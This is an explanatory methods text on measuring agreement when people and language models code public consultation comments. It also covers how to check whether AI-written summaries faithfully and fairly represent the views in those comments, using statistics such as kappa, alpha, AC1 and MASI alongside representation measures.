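| They disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Najera and colleagues conclude that the rubric suppressed disagreement without resolving it. They argue that many comments support several reasonable readings, and that a fixed list hides this from officials. A human annotator labelled 40 of the comments and changed 21 of those labels after seeing the models' labels, more than any model changed. Nine of the new labels matched nothing that the annotator or the models had first suggested. Seeing other wording can prompt changes by itself, but this suggests that many comments had no single obvious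 label.

A simpler explanation for much of the original disagreement is that the models worded similar ideas differently. The study classes one comment as a deep disagreement, though it received labels such as "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access", and all four models agreed that its writer opposed the rule. Even a single model rarely reused its own labels. Its sets of labels under two versions of the instructions overlapped by only 0.13 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for different models. In the exercise with 40 comments, the models and the annotator produced 150 different labels, which the team merged into 34 groups with similar meanings.

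Even when the rubric gave every model the same 17 labels, the models disagreed on the theme of 61.4% of comments, so differences in wording cannot explain this disagreement. It may be partly because the models had to choose one argument per comment. Haynes-Maslow and colleagues allowed several codes and recorded 1,949 mentions of arguments in 303 comments, an average of more than six per comment, including repeats. One convenience-store worker objected to the number of items shops would have to display and to the waste when fresh food spoiled. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden" and Gemini labelled it "Inventory waste". Both labels are accurate, and a codebook that allowed several codes per comment could record both points.

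The rubric's entries may have caused further splits. It listed "Food access" and "Access to Healthy Food" as separate arguments, as it did "Nutrition" and "Health", and its definitions had no exclusion rules for choosing between them. The models also received only 17 of the original 20 codes. The missing three covered requests for clear guidance, more time, and technical or financial help, which made up 91 of the 1,949 mentions in the earlier study. A model could answer "Unknown" and add a short description, but no listed code fitted a shopkeeper who mainly asked for more time.

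Differences in wording therefore probably account for much of the rise from 1.4% to 29.9%, though the study does not measure how much. Someone could measure this by sorting the models' original labels into the full set of codes, without knowing which model wrote them, and recounting. It would also help to count each form letter once, since 475 of the comments were near-copies of one of nine letters and a disagreement over a popular letter is counted again for every copy. Najera and colleagues are still right that a rubric can hide arguments. If the convenience-store worker's comment counts only as a complaint about cost, the point about spoiled food disappears from the totals.

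### The objection from reflexive thematic analysis

Some researchers reject the idea that coders should agree. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher reads the material closely and builds themes through interpretation, without a codebook. In *One size fits all?*, they describe a reviewer who asked how they had tried to avoid bias in such a study. They reply that trying to demonstrate reliable coding in this kind of research is "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless". They treat the researcher's own perspective as a resource for the analysis, and they expect a second person with different experience to see different things.

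They also mean something different by a theme. Braun and Clarke, in *Towards good practice in thematic analysis*, contrast a topic, such as "good experiences of healthcare", with an interpretation, such as "validation of my personhood", which can connect remarks about different topics. Two coders could easily agree on which remarks mention healthcare and still miss what those remarks have in common. Training coders until they agree may push them towards the more obvious reading.

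Some of these researchers extend the objection to AI. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*, argue that this kind of analysis requires a human with a point of view. The article represents 419 researchers from 32 countries. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of their concerns but thinks they do not justify rejecting every use of AI. Greenhalgh distinguishes analysis that AI leads from analysis that people lead.

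But a consultation report usually makes a different kind of claim. If the council reads that eight of 100 residents objected to losing disabled parking, it will assume that another careful person using the same definition would also find about eight. If a second coder finds three, or 20, the council needs to know. *Inter coder agreement in qualitative coding* likewise describes agreement statistics as appropriate when people who did not help write the codebook should be able to reproduce the coding.

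Braun and Clarke allow for this reply. They advise researchers who want summaries of topics to choose a method designed for that purpose, and they accept that codebooks work well in applied research with fixed questions and deadlines. Researchers at Britain's National Centre for Social Research developed one codebook method for social policy in the 1980s. Braun and Clarke note that users of these methods don't usually treat agreement between coders as a mark of quality. But a report that turns codes into counts needs some evidence that the counts are repeatable.

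The same report may also contain interpretation, such as an analyst's conclusion that residents who wrote about parking, cost and bus times all distrusted the council. The report could give agreement figures for the count of eight and present the conclusion about distrust as the analyst's interpretation, with the comments that led to it.

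## Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two coders independently apply the finished codebook to the council's 100 bus-lane comments. Each finds eight comments that object to losing disabled parking. Their totals match, but only five comments appear in both sets.

| | Coder 2: disabled parking | Coder 2: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: disabled parking | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Coder 1: not | 3 | 89 | 92 |
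| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Researchers usually summarize a table like this with a single statistic. For a theme as rare as disabled parking, the measured agreement depends heavily on which statistic they choose.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement, or Aₒ, is the share of comments to which both coders gave the same label:

Aₒ = (5 + 89) ÷ 100 = .94

Nearly all of this agreement comes from the 89 comments that neither coder marked, and two careless coders would agree on most of those too. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example from *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004). If 95% of items belong to one category and two coders assign labels at random in that proportion, they will agree on 90.5% of the items.

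Cohen's kappa (κ), which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It is the agreement that the coders achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) ÷ (1 − Aₑ)

Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find it, an evaluator takes each category k, multiplies the share of comments that coder 1 put there (p₁ₖ) by the share that coder 2 put there (p₂ₖ), and adds up the results:

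Aₑ = Σ p₁ₖ p₂ₖ = (.08 × .08) + (.92 × .92) = .8528

κ = (.94 − .8528) ÷ (1 − .8528) = .592

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) has the same reference points but starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines them as follows for every ordered pair of labels i and j:

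Dₒ = Σ oᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ ÷ n

Dₑ = Σ nᵢ nⱼ dᵢⱼ ÷ (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of labels, which is 200 because each comment has two. The coders used label i a total of nᵢ times and label j a total of nⱼ times. The count oᵢⱼ is how often i and j occur together on one comment, counting each comment once in each direction. The distance dᵢⱼ is 0 if the labels are the same and 1 if they differ.

The coders used "disabled parking" 16 times and "not" 184 times. They disagreed on six comments, which count as 12 mismatches because each counts in both directions:

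Dₒ = 12 ÷ 200 = .06

Dₑ = (2 × 16 × 184) ÷ (200 × 199) = .1479

α = 1 − .06 ÷ .1479 = .594

Kappa and alpha are nearly equal here, as they usually are. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each coder used each label, while alpha pools the labels of all the coders. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooling for tests of reliability, because the evaluator wants to know whether the procedure would give the same result with different coders. Alpha also works with any number of coders and with missing labels.

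Neither coefficient means much unless the coders worked separately. If they settle the hard cases together first, their agreement no longer shows whether anyone else could reproduce the coding. According to Artstein and Poesio's summary, Krippendorff advises using at least three coders, choosing them by stated criteria and fixing the written instructions in advance.

### Rare themes and the prevalence debate

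Six disagreements lower kappa less when a theme is common. If each coder had marked 60 comments as mentioning faster buses, and 57 of those were the same, raw agreement would again be 94%, but kappa would be .88. Raw agreement is most misleading for minority views because they are rare. A coder who missed every mention of disabled parking would still agree with a careful colleague on 92 of the 100 comments.

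Artstein and Poesio show why kappa is more informative here. When a theme is rare and both coders mark it equally often, kappa is close to the share of one coder's marked comments that the other also marked. In the bus-lane case that share is 5 ÷ 8, or .625. Subtracting a small correction of 3 ÷ 92 gives a kappa of .592, so the 89 comments that neither coder marked have almost no effect.

Some statisticians regard this sensitivity as a defect. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives the example of two raters who look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118 and they disagree about the other seven, so they agree on 94.4% of cases. Yet Scott's pi, a close relative of alpha, is −.03, which is slightly worse than chance. Gwet calls this a paradox and attributes it to how these coefficients estimate chance agreement. In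 his view, agreement is due to chance only when at least one rater is guessing, and raters guess on only some cases.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two categories, a guess produces agreement half the time. Gwet estimates how often raters guess as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases that they put in one of the categories. This is highest when the labels split evenly and close to zero when one label dominates. Multiplying by one half gives:

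Aₑ = 2π(1 − π) = 2 × .08 × .92 = .1472

AC1 = (.94 − .1472) ÷ (1 − .1472) = .93

The same coders therefore score .59 or .93. The table adds the common theme and the coder who missed disabled parking entirely.

| Marks on 100 comments | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 by each coder, 57 shared | 94% | .88 | .88 |
| 8 by each coder, 5 shared | 94% | .59 | .93 |
| 8 by one coder, none by the other | 92% | 0 | .91 |

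In the last row, a coder who found none of the eight comments scores .91, which is a serious problem for anyone using AC1 to check minority views. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Gwet's definition also keeps AC1's chance term from exceeding .5, even if some coders classify at random.

Gwet is right that a low kappa doesn't prove that coders were guessing. Artstein and Poesio accept that most labels can be correct when kappa is low. But they argue that reliability means being able to tell categories apart, which coders show only by agreeing on the rare category. Gwet's two raters never agreed that a person lacked the trait. For a consultation, Artstein and Poesio's argument seems stronger, because the council needs to know whether coders can recognise the eight objections. An evaluator who reports AC1 should also publish the full table of counts. According to *Some common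 statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, and the verbal labels researchers attach to kappa do not suit AC1.

### How high is high enough?

Researchers often judge alpha by two cut-offs from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. They treat values of .80 or above as reliable, values from .667 to .80 as good enough for tentative conclusions, and lower values as unreliable. Artstein and Poesio trace how these cut-offs spread through computational linguistics after Jean Carletta recommended them in 1996. Krippendorff had offered the lower cut-off cautiously, and by 2004 he was calling even .800 "a pretty low standard".

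The cut-offs are conventions, and other fields use different ones. On a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which is popular in medicine, kappas between .4 and .6 count as "moderate" agreement and those between .6 and .8 as "substantial". *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (Hila and Hauser, 2025) compared ChatGPT's sorting of US Supreme Court case summaries into 21 policy areas with existing human labels. The best method reached a kappa of .744 and an alpha of .746. The kappa is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, but the alpha supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's cut-offs.

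*Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) argues that the agreement a project needs depends on how it will use the labels. The bus-lane coders' alpha of .59 falls below both of Krippendorff's cut-offs. Their labels may still be enough to tell the council that some residents object to losing disabled parking, since both coders found that objection in five of the same comments, but they are weak support for reporting that exactly eight residents object.

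In a small sample, changing one label can also move alpha across a cut-off. If coder 2 also marked one of the comments that only coder 1 had marked, alpha would rise from .59 to .68, passing the lower cut-off. A confidence interval would show this uncertainty. Researchers can estimate one for alpha by bootstrapping, which means recalculating alpha on many random resamples of the comments.

Krippendorff also recommends a test sample in which every category would produce at least five agreements by chance. Two coders who each use a label on 8% of comments would both choose it by chance on only 0.64% of them, so five chance agreements would take about 780 comments. The council received only 100, so the estimate for disabled parking will be imprecise even if both coders label every comment.

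### Comments with several codes

A resident who wants faster buses but fears losing the disabled bay outside the chemist has made two points. If one coder records both and the other records only faster buses, the coders partly agree, but ordinary kappa would count a complete mismatch between their sets of codes. Alpha can give partial credit if the evaluator replaces the distance of 0 or 1 with a graded one. Passonneau's MASI distance does this for sets:

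d = 1 − J × M

J is the number of codes that both coders chose, divided by the number that either chose. M is 1 if the coders' sets of codes are identical, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a code that the other lacks, and 0 if they share no codes.

| Comment | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Faster buses, disabled parking | Faster buses | .67 |
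| B | Cost | Cost | 0 |
| C | Faster buses | Faster buses | 0 |
| D | Disabled parking | Disabled parking | 0 |

For comment A, J is 1/2 and M is 2/3, so the distance is 1 − 1/3, or .67. The average distance over the four comments, Dₒ, is .167. The eight sets of codes in the table form 28 pairs, and the average distance over those pairs, Dₑ, is .762. Alpha is therefore 1 − .167 ÷ .762, or .78.

If any difference between sets counted as complete disagreement, alpha would be .70. With 1 − J as the distance, it would be .83. The coders' work is the same in all three calculations, so an alpha for sets of codes means little unless researchers report which distance they used. Artstein and Poesio studied how people mark what a word such as "that" refers to in a conversation, and alpha for the same experiment ranged from .122 to .998 depending on how they measured disagreement. They concluded that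 the usual cut-offs no longer apply once researchers use graded distances.

Partial credit also makes omissions look less serious. Coder 2 missed one of the two comments about disabled parking, yet the MASI-based alpha of .78 is close to the cut-off for reliable coding. Artstein warns that a single overall coefficient can hide variation between items and between coders, so an evaluator should also calculate agreement for each theme, especially the rare ones.

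### People and models using the same codebook

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* used these measures to test whether models could replace human coders. The researchers took 14 published political science studies and chose one yes-or-no concept from each, such as whether a text contained negative campaigning. For each concept, 13 models and the three researchers, all PhD students, labelled the same 100 randomly chosen texts using the same codebook. The researchers did not practise together or discuss hard cases. Another 165 people, recruited online, each labelled 20 texts.

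The researchers divided the concepts into two groups of seven by how well the three students agreed on them. In the higher-agreement group, the students' average alpha with each other was .61, and the 12 models other than Mistral 7B, the oldest, each averaged between .47 and .64 with the students. In the lower-agreement group, the students averaged .28 with each other, and the same 12 models averaged between .29 and .44 with them. The people recruited online agreed with the students less than the models did.

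Texts that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for the models. In the group with higher agreement, the models matched the third student about 89% of the time when the other two gave a text the same label, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed. The researchers attribute much of this to ambiguous texts and unclear rules. When they rewrote one codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the students' alpha rose from about .27 to .64, and most of the recent models improved too. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

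The students' results also show how raw agreement can hide trouble with rare themes:

| Concept | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | .87 |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | .73 |
| Climate security | 87.3% | .43 |
| Western dysfunction | 88.7% | .39 |
| Fund allocation | 85.3% | .38 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | .37 |

For each of the last four concepts, fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes". The students agreed slightly more often about commercial issues than about fiscal policy, yet alpha for commercial issues was half as high.

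Matching human coders is not much of an achievement when the humans agree so little. The students' agreement reached .667 on only three of the 14 concepts, and .80 on one. They would probably have done better with training, and with codebooks written by specialists rather than reconstructed from published articles. The study gives good reason not to assume that the person is right whenever a person and a model disagree, but less reason to trust either on a rare concept.

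The researchers suggest reporting a range when texts remain ambiguous. They count every ambiguous text as "no" for the lower figure and as "yes" for the upper one. If the council treated all six disputed comments as ambiguous, it could report that between five and 11 residents objected to losing disabled parking. The range holds only if all the other comments are labelled correctly.

### A benchmark on refugees' needs

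Agreement was much higher in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026). The study comes from KoboToolbox, which makes data-collection software for aid organisations and has developed its own AI coding feature. To avoid using refugees' real interviews, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 150 accounts of unmet needs in a refugee camp from outlines the researchers had drafted. Two experienced coders independently chose the main need in each account from nine categories, including "Other" and "Unrelated response". They disagreed on 5.3% of the accounts (alpha = .938), and a lead researcher settled those cases.

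The team then tested 46 configurations of 20 models, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. Each configuration coded every account seven times, and its most frequent answer became its final code. 32 configurations reached an alpha of at least .80 against the agreed human codes. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored .922, and the worst, Mistral Large 3, scored .169. Extended reasoning made a large difference. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored .651 without it and .838 with it.

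These scores probably reflect how clear the accounts were more than how well models code in general. The human coders called the accounts challenging but agreed on nearly all of them, and real interviews may be messier. One of the models tested had written the accounts, although the researchers found no sign that this helped it.

Configurations with a high overall alpha could also be weak on particular themes. The team looked closely at 14 of the most reliable configurations, and six of them correctly coded fewer than 80% of the accounts in which discrimination was the main need. These six tended to record the service the person had been denied instead. A refugee turned away from a clinic because of her ethnicity would then count as needing medical treatment, and an aid agency might send more doctors to a clinic that still refused to see her. One of the six, GPT-oss-120b, had a higher overall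 alpha (.876) than Claude Opus 4.6 (.853), which recognised discrimination well.

### When coders make the same mistake

The humanitarian team could find these errors because it had human codes to compare with the models' codes. Agreement between coders can't reveal an error that all of them make. Suppose eight bus-lane comments object to losing disabled parking, and each coder finds only five of them and marks nothing else. Each coder could miss a different three, or they could all miss the same three, perhaps because those residents wrote about a mother who can't walk far and never used the word "disabled".

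| | Both miss the same three | Each misses a different three |
|---|---|---|
| Objections found by each coder | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Objections found by at least one coder | 5 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 100% | 94% |
| Alpha | 1 | .37 |

All four coders are equally accurate. The two who agreed perfectly missed the same three objections, so reviewing their disagreements would not recover them. The pair with an alpha of .37 found all eight between them, and anyone who reviewed their disagreements would see every one. If both pairs coded the supporters' comments perfectly, the first pair's results would also be slanted against the opponents, and the agreement figures would not reveal it. Reporting a range for ambiguous comments would not help either, because with no disputed comments the range would run from five to five.

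Artstein and Poesio recommend using more than two coders, which makes it less likely that everyone will share the same odd reading of the instructions. This helps only if the additional coders can make different mistakes.

Repeated runs of one model mostly can't correct each other's mistakes the way independent coders can. Each run uses the same trained model and the same instructions, so the runs differ only through randomness in how the model produces its answer. If seven independent coders each had a 3-in-8 chance of missing a comment, all seven would miss it about once in 1,000 times. But if a model consistently misreads the comment, all seven runs will miss it, and a majority vote will keep the mistake. Marston and colleagues report that their reliable configurations gave each account the same code in all seven runs, including accounts they coded wrongly. Agreement between runs shows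 that a model is stable, and an evaluator should not count the runs as separate coders.

Different models are better checks on each other than one model is on itself, and in the codebook audit they agreed with each other less than any one model agreed with itself. But they are not fully independent, because developers train them on much of the same public text, and two versions from one company may also share data and training methods. In the humanitarian benchmark, 13 of the 14 configurations made a disproportionate share of their errors on physical safety, and none was strong at recognising needs that belonged under "Other". Some of this may be due to the accounts, since the human coders also found "Other" difficult. Whatever the cause, another model with the same weakness would have agreed with these models without correcting their errors.

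Coders with different backgrounds, or models from different developers working alongside people, are more likely to expose a shared mistake. Someone should also read comments that no coder marked. In the bus-lane case, if both coders missed the same three objections, those objections would be among 95 unmarked comments. Reading 20 of the 95 at random would give a 51% chance of finding at least one.

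## Comparing what the summary says with what people said

Once coders have labelled the 100 bus-lane comments, an evaluator can check a summary against them. The evaluator has to check both that the comments support the summary's claims and that the summary covers the views in the comments, because the first check alone can't reveal a missing view.

### Checking in both directions

The procedure has four steps:

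1. Split the summary into single claims. "Supporters said it would make buses faster and more reliable" contains two.
2. Check each claim against the comments. This gives the summary's faithfulness, which computer scientists call precision.
3. List the points in the comments and look for each one in the summary. This gives the summary's coverage, or recall.
4. Sort the summary's claims by view, using the same codebook as for the comments, and compare each view's share of the summary with its share of the comments.

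The faithfulness score depends partly on how finely the evaluator splits the text. Suppose the short bus-lane summary had said that the lane would make buses "faster, more reliable and cheaper", and no resident had mentioned fares. One of its three sentences would contain an error, giving a score of 67%. If the evaluator split the same summary into six claims, one would be wrong and the score would be 83%. *QAPyramid* (2024) points out that even a refined definition of the smallest unit, one that needs no further splitting, is ambiguous. It proposes a stricter rule that turns a text into questions and answers about who did what. Evaluators should apply the same rule to every summary they compare.

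### From the Pyramid method to key points

Researchers were comparing summaries unit by unit long before language models could write good ones. In the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), several people summarise the same documents and annotators list the facts in those summaries. A fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. For example, four people summarised articles about the Lockerbie bombing. All four reported the accusation against two Libyans, which therefore had a weight of 4, and three gave the year of the indictment, for a weight of 3. A new summary then gets a score:

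score = total weight of its facts ÷ highest total possible with that number of facts

Suppose two facts have a weight of 4 and four have a weight of 3. The highest possible total for a summary with four facts is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with one fact of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one of weight 1 would score 11 ÷ 14, or .79. Six different summaries could get full marks, because any two of the four facts of weight 3 will do. This fits Nenkova and Passonneau's premise that no single best summary exists. When they separately marked up one set of summaries, their agreement, measured by alpha, was .81. They also found that stable scores required at least five reference summaries.

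But the weights come from the people who write the reference summaries, which is a problem when the source is a set of opinions. If five people summarised the bus-lane comments and none mentioned disabled parking, that objection would have no weight. A new summary that included it would score lower than one that used the space for a more popular point. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) reviews later versions, which dropped the weights or automated the listing of facts but still began with reference summaries.

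Key point analysis, developed at IBM, instead weights each point by how many arguments in the source match it. In *From Arguments to Key Points*, Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020) matched individual arguments to short statements called key points. They found that a few key points per topic usually covered the vast majority of arguments, and that an expert could often predict them. In *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020) extracted key points automatically and tried the method on municipal surveys.

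The number of arguments that match a key point is close to a count of opinions. But key points about faster buses and cost would cover the vast majority of the bus-lane comments and still miss disabled parking. An expert's predictions would help only if the expert thought of parking.

### How a small total can hide a lost view

Suppose the council now receives a longer AI report on the same comments, with ten sentences that each express one view. Seven are about faster buses, three are about cost and none is about disabled parking.

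| View | Comments | Share of comments | Sentences | Share of sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster buses | 60 | .60 | 7 | .70 | +.10 |
| Cost | 32 | .32 | 3 | .30 | −.02 |
| Disabled parking | 8 | .08 | 0 | 0 | −.08 |

The simplest overall measure is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

distance = ½ × (.10 + .02 + .08) = .10

A distance of 0 would mean that the shares matched exactly. Here, a tenth of the space would have to move to a different view. A report with five sentences on buses, four on cost and one on parking also has a distance of .10, even though it includes all three views. The measure can make leaving out a view look like a small error, because dropping a view completely adds no more to the distance than that view's share of the comments. In a consultation with 50,000 replies, a report could leave out a view held by 500 people and add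 only .01.

An evaluator can expose the loss by calculating a figure for each view:

representation ratio = share of sentences ÷ share of comments

The ratio is 1.17 for faster buses, 0.94 for cost and 0 for disabled parking. Reporting the lowest ratio next to the overall distance shows readers that a view is missing from the summary.

*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) borrows a cut-off for such ratios from US employment law, where regulators compare the rates at which a company hires different groups. Applied to summaries, the rule is that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In the ten-sentence report, cost just passes (.94 ÷ 1.17 ≈ .80) and disabled parking fails.

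However, the cut-off is too strict for short reports. A ten-sentence report matches the comments most closely with six sentences on buses, three on cost and one on parking. Parking then has a ratio of 1.25, and cost fails because its ratio is only 75% of parking's. No other split of ten sentences among these three views would pass either. A ratio of .75 may therefore only reflect rounding, though a ratio of 0 is a clear warning at any length.

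*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) uses a method from voting theory to give each person a similar figure. It treats the items in a summary as purchases and calculates how much each person would contribute to the ones that represent them. If ten sentences cost one unit each and the people behind each view split the price of its sentences equally, each supporter of the lane would pay .12, each person worried about cost would pay .09, and those worried about parking would pay nothing. An even share would be .10. The researchers tested the method on a summary whose hand labels had suggested it was unbalanced. With equal splitting, the average contribution was .27 and .29 for two over-represented topics and .12 for an under-represented one.

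Some opinions also have an order, from strongly against to strongly in favour, which the simple distance ignores. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon, 2026), a study of how to pick reviews for an AI system to summarise, uses a scale from −30 to +30 in steps of 10. Suppose a summary presents a tenth of the comments as +30 when they were really −30. The simple distance would be .10, the same as if the summary had presented them as −20. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the share of comments that moved by how far they moved. It would be 6 for the reversal (.10 × 60) and 1 for the smaller change (.10 × 10).

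This is a better measure of errors in strength of feeling, but it doesn't suit a list of reasons, because cost is no closer to faster buses than disabled parking is.

### Three ways to share out the space

All of these measures except the simple count of missing views assume that a summary should match the proportions in its source. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) contrasts this standard, proportional representation, with equal representation, which gives each group the same amount of text regardless of its share of the source.

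Equal space makes sense when the number of people on each side carries little information. A leaflet explaining a referendum to undecided voters should probably give both sides the same space, even if one has more supporters. The same may be true of an open consultation in which one side organised a letter-writing campaign. But how much space each side gets depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. In the bus-lane debate, each side gets five of the ten sentences if the groups are for and against. If the groups are the three views instead, the opponents get about two-thirds of the space because they hold two of those views, even though they wrote 40% of the comments.

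Proportional space is easier to defend when the report is meant to describe how opinion divides in a known population, such as the respondents to a representative survey. In an open consultation, it reflects the balance only among the people who chose to respond. It can also leave out a small view entirely, since 8% of ten sentences is less than one sentence. Proportional space matters less when the report gives the counts. If it states that "Sixty people supported the lane and 40 opposed it", readers know the proportions however many sentences follow on each side.

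A third standard guarantees a place to any sizeable group whose members want the same thing. Researchers who study voting call it justified representation. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) applied it in *Question the Questions* to public deliberations, where participants submit questions and only a few reach a panel of experts. If n people share k places, a group of at least n/k is large enough to deserve one. The selection W fails if such a group, S, would be better served by a single omitted question, q:

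lowest uᵢ(q) in S > highest vᵢ(W) in S

Here uᵢ(q) is how well question q represents person i, and vᵢ(W) is how well the best question in the selection represents that person. In other words, the omitted question represents every member of the group better than any selected question represents any of them. De and colleagues also score selections by dividing the size of the largest group with such a complaint by n/k. A selection meets the standard if its score is below 1.

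With 100 residents and ten sentences, n/k is 10. The eight residents who wrote about disabled parking have a complaint, but their group is smaller than 10, so the report scores 8 ÷ 10, or .80, and passes. Their group would be large enough if the report had at least 13 sentences, because 100 ÷ 13 is 7.7.

The table applies the three standards to different ways of dividing ten sentences. It assumes that one sentence about a view is enough to represent everyone who holds it.

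| Sentences on buses, cost and parking | Distance from the comments' shares | Gap between largest and smallest share | Largest group left out | Meets the group guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | .02 | .50 | None | Yes |
| 7, 3, 0 | .10 | .70 | 8 people | Yes |
| 5, 4, 1 | .10 | .40 | None | Yes |
| 4, 3, 3 | .22 | .10 | None | Yes |
| 9, 0, 1 | .32 | .90 | 32 people | No |
| 1, 9, 0 | .58 | .90 | 8 people | Yes |

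The last row shows that a report can meet the guarantee and still badly mislead the council. A report with one sentence on faster buses and nine on cost passes because every group of ten or more has a sentence. The guarantee works best as a minimum for something with a fixed number of places, such as an agenda or a list of questions. An evaluator can combine it with either of the other standards.

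The threshold can also be adjusted. If the council decided beforehand to protect any group of five or more, the report that ignored disabled parking would fail. That seems right here, since the council may have legal duties to disabled residents regardless of how many wrote in.

De and colleagues audited 12 question sessions from three deliberations, on US electoral reform, AI chatbots and AI agents. The questions chosen by human moderators failed the standard in six sessions. The worst session had 293 submitted questions for 11 places and scored 2.23, which means that one omitted question would have served a group of about 60 people better. GPT-4o wrote 100 alternative selections for each session. Their average score was better than the moderators' in ten of the 12 sessions, though in three it was still above 1. The best of the 100 selections met the standard in every session.

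These results depend on a guess about which questions participants would have liked to hear, since nobody asked them directly. The researchers estimated this from the similarity between each person's own question and the others, using software that turns sentences into numbers. Such software is fairly good at recognising duplicate questions, but two questions on the same subject can look alike even when the people who wrote them have different worries. The researchers also used the same measure to pick the best of the 100 selections and to score it. The moderators weren't trying to maximise that measure and may have had other reasons for their choices.

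The choice of standard can change which system looks best. In *WARP*, five models judged answers written from different selections of reviews. A method designed to match proportions beat one designed for variety by eight percentage points when the models judged whether an answer reflected how common each view was. The two methods were about equal when the models judged only whether the answer mentioned every view. An evaluator who picks the standard after seeing the scores could choose whether the proportional method looks better or the two look equal.

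### Which views lose space in practice

An early study of political opinions found that the models gave too little space to the right. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, gave nine small models 300 sets of 20 tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split between left and right, a third were 75% left-leaning and a third were 75% right-leaning. ChatGPT broke each summary into single opinions, and a classifier labelled each opinion as left or right. To see which side lost space, the researchers used a measure with a sign:

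bias = ½ × [(left − right in the tweets) − (left − right in the summary)]

When there are only two sides, the bias equals the right's share of the summary minus its share of the tweets. In the right-leaning sets, right-leaning opinions made up 75% of the tweets but only about 40% to 55% of the summaries, depending on the model, so the average bias ranged from −.20 to −.35.

A pull towards an even split doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the left should then have lost just as much space in the left-leaning sets, where the bias ranged from −.04 to +.12. Errors by the classifier, which was right about 92% of the time on test tweets, could account for some of the difference. The models were versions of BART, GPT-2 and T5, which are now mostly of historical interest. Their size had no clear relationship with their bias.

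The same three researchers tested a remedy in *REFER*. They prompted models to count how many tweets or reviews took each side before writing the summary. They tried this with five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3, on 900 sets of tweets and 900 sets of product reviews, with the same three mixtures as before. Results were best when the prompt also told the model to be fair or to think step by step. With step-by-step prompts, counting first reduced the larger Llama's average bias on tweets from 38.4 to 33.0 on a 100-point scale, but increased the smaller Llama's bias on reviews from 25.5 to 30.0. In one example, the smaller model wrote the summary without counting first. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* also describes the counting step as less reliable in smaller models.

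The summaries were still far from proportional after the improvements. Giving the models the true counts worked better than asking them to count, so an analyst who has already coded the comments should include the totals in the prompt.

The study also classed each summary as fair or unfair. In 19 of the 25 combinations of model and ordinary prompt, exactly 66.67% of the tweet summaries were unfair. The same share of the tweet sets had a lopsided mixture, so the models may have been writing roughly balanced summaries whatever the input. If so, most of the summaries met the equal standard but failed the proportional one.

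Newer models show the same conflict between standards. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models summarise news coverage of 181 events, using 742 articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. They scored the summaries on five measures: the gap between the most and least represented political leanings, the distance from the mix of leanings in the articles, neutrality of tone, the people and organisations mentioned, and the sentiment towards them.

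Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the version with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had the smallest gap between leanings, at .48, but the largest distance from the articles' mixture, at .54. The version with 4 billion parameters had a gap of .59 and a distance of .41. Of these two, the 12-billion version is the better choice if the goal is equal space for each leaning, and the 4-billion version is better if the goal is space in proportion to the articles.

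This makes the study's main finding about model size less useful than it sounds. Huang and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models were the fairest overall, but that ranking combines all five measures, and they found no clear trend with size in the gap between leanings. The largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, had the smallest gap in its family but the largest distance from the articles' mixture. The evidence supports testing a model before use rather than assuming that a bigger one will be fairer or that a medium-sized one is the safe choice. All 13 models are also well behind the best now available.

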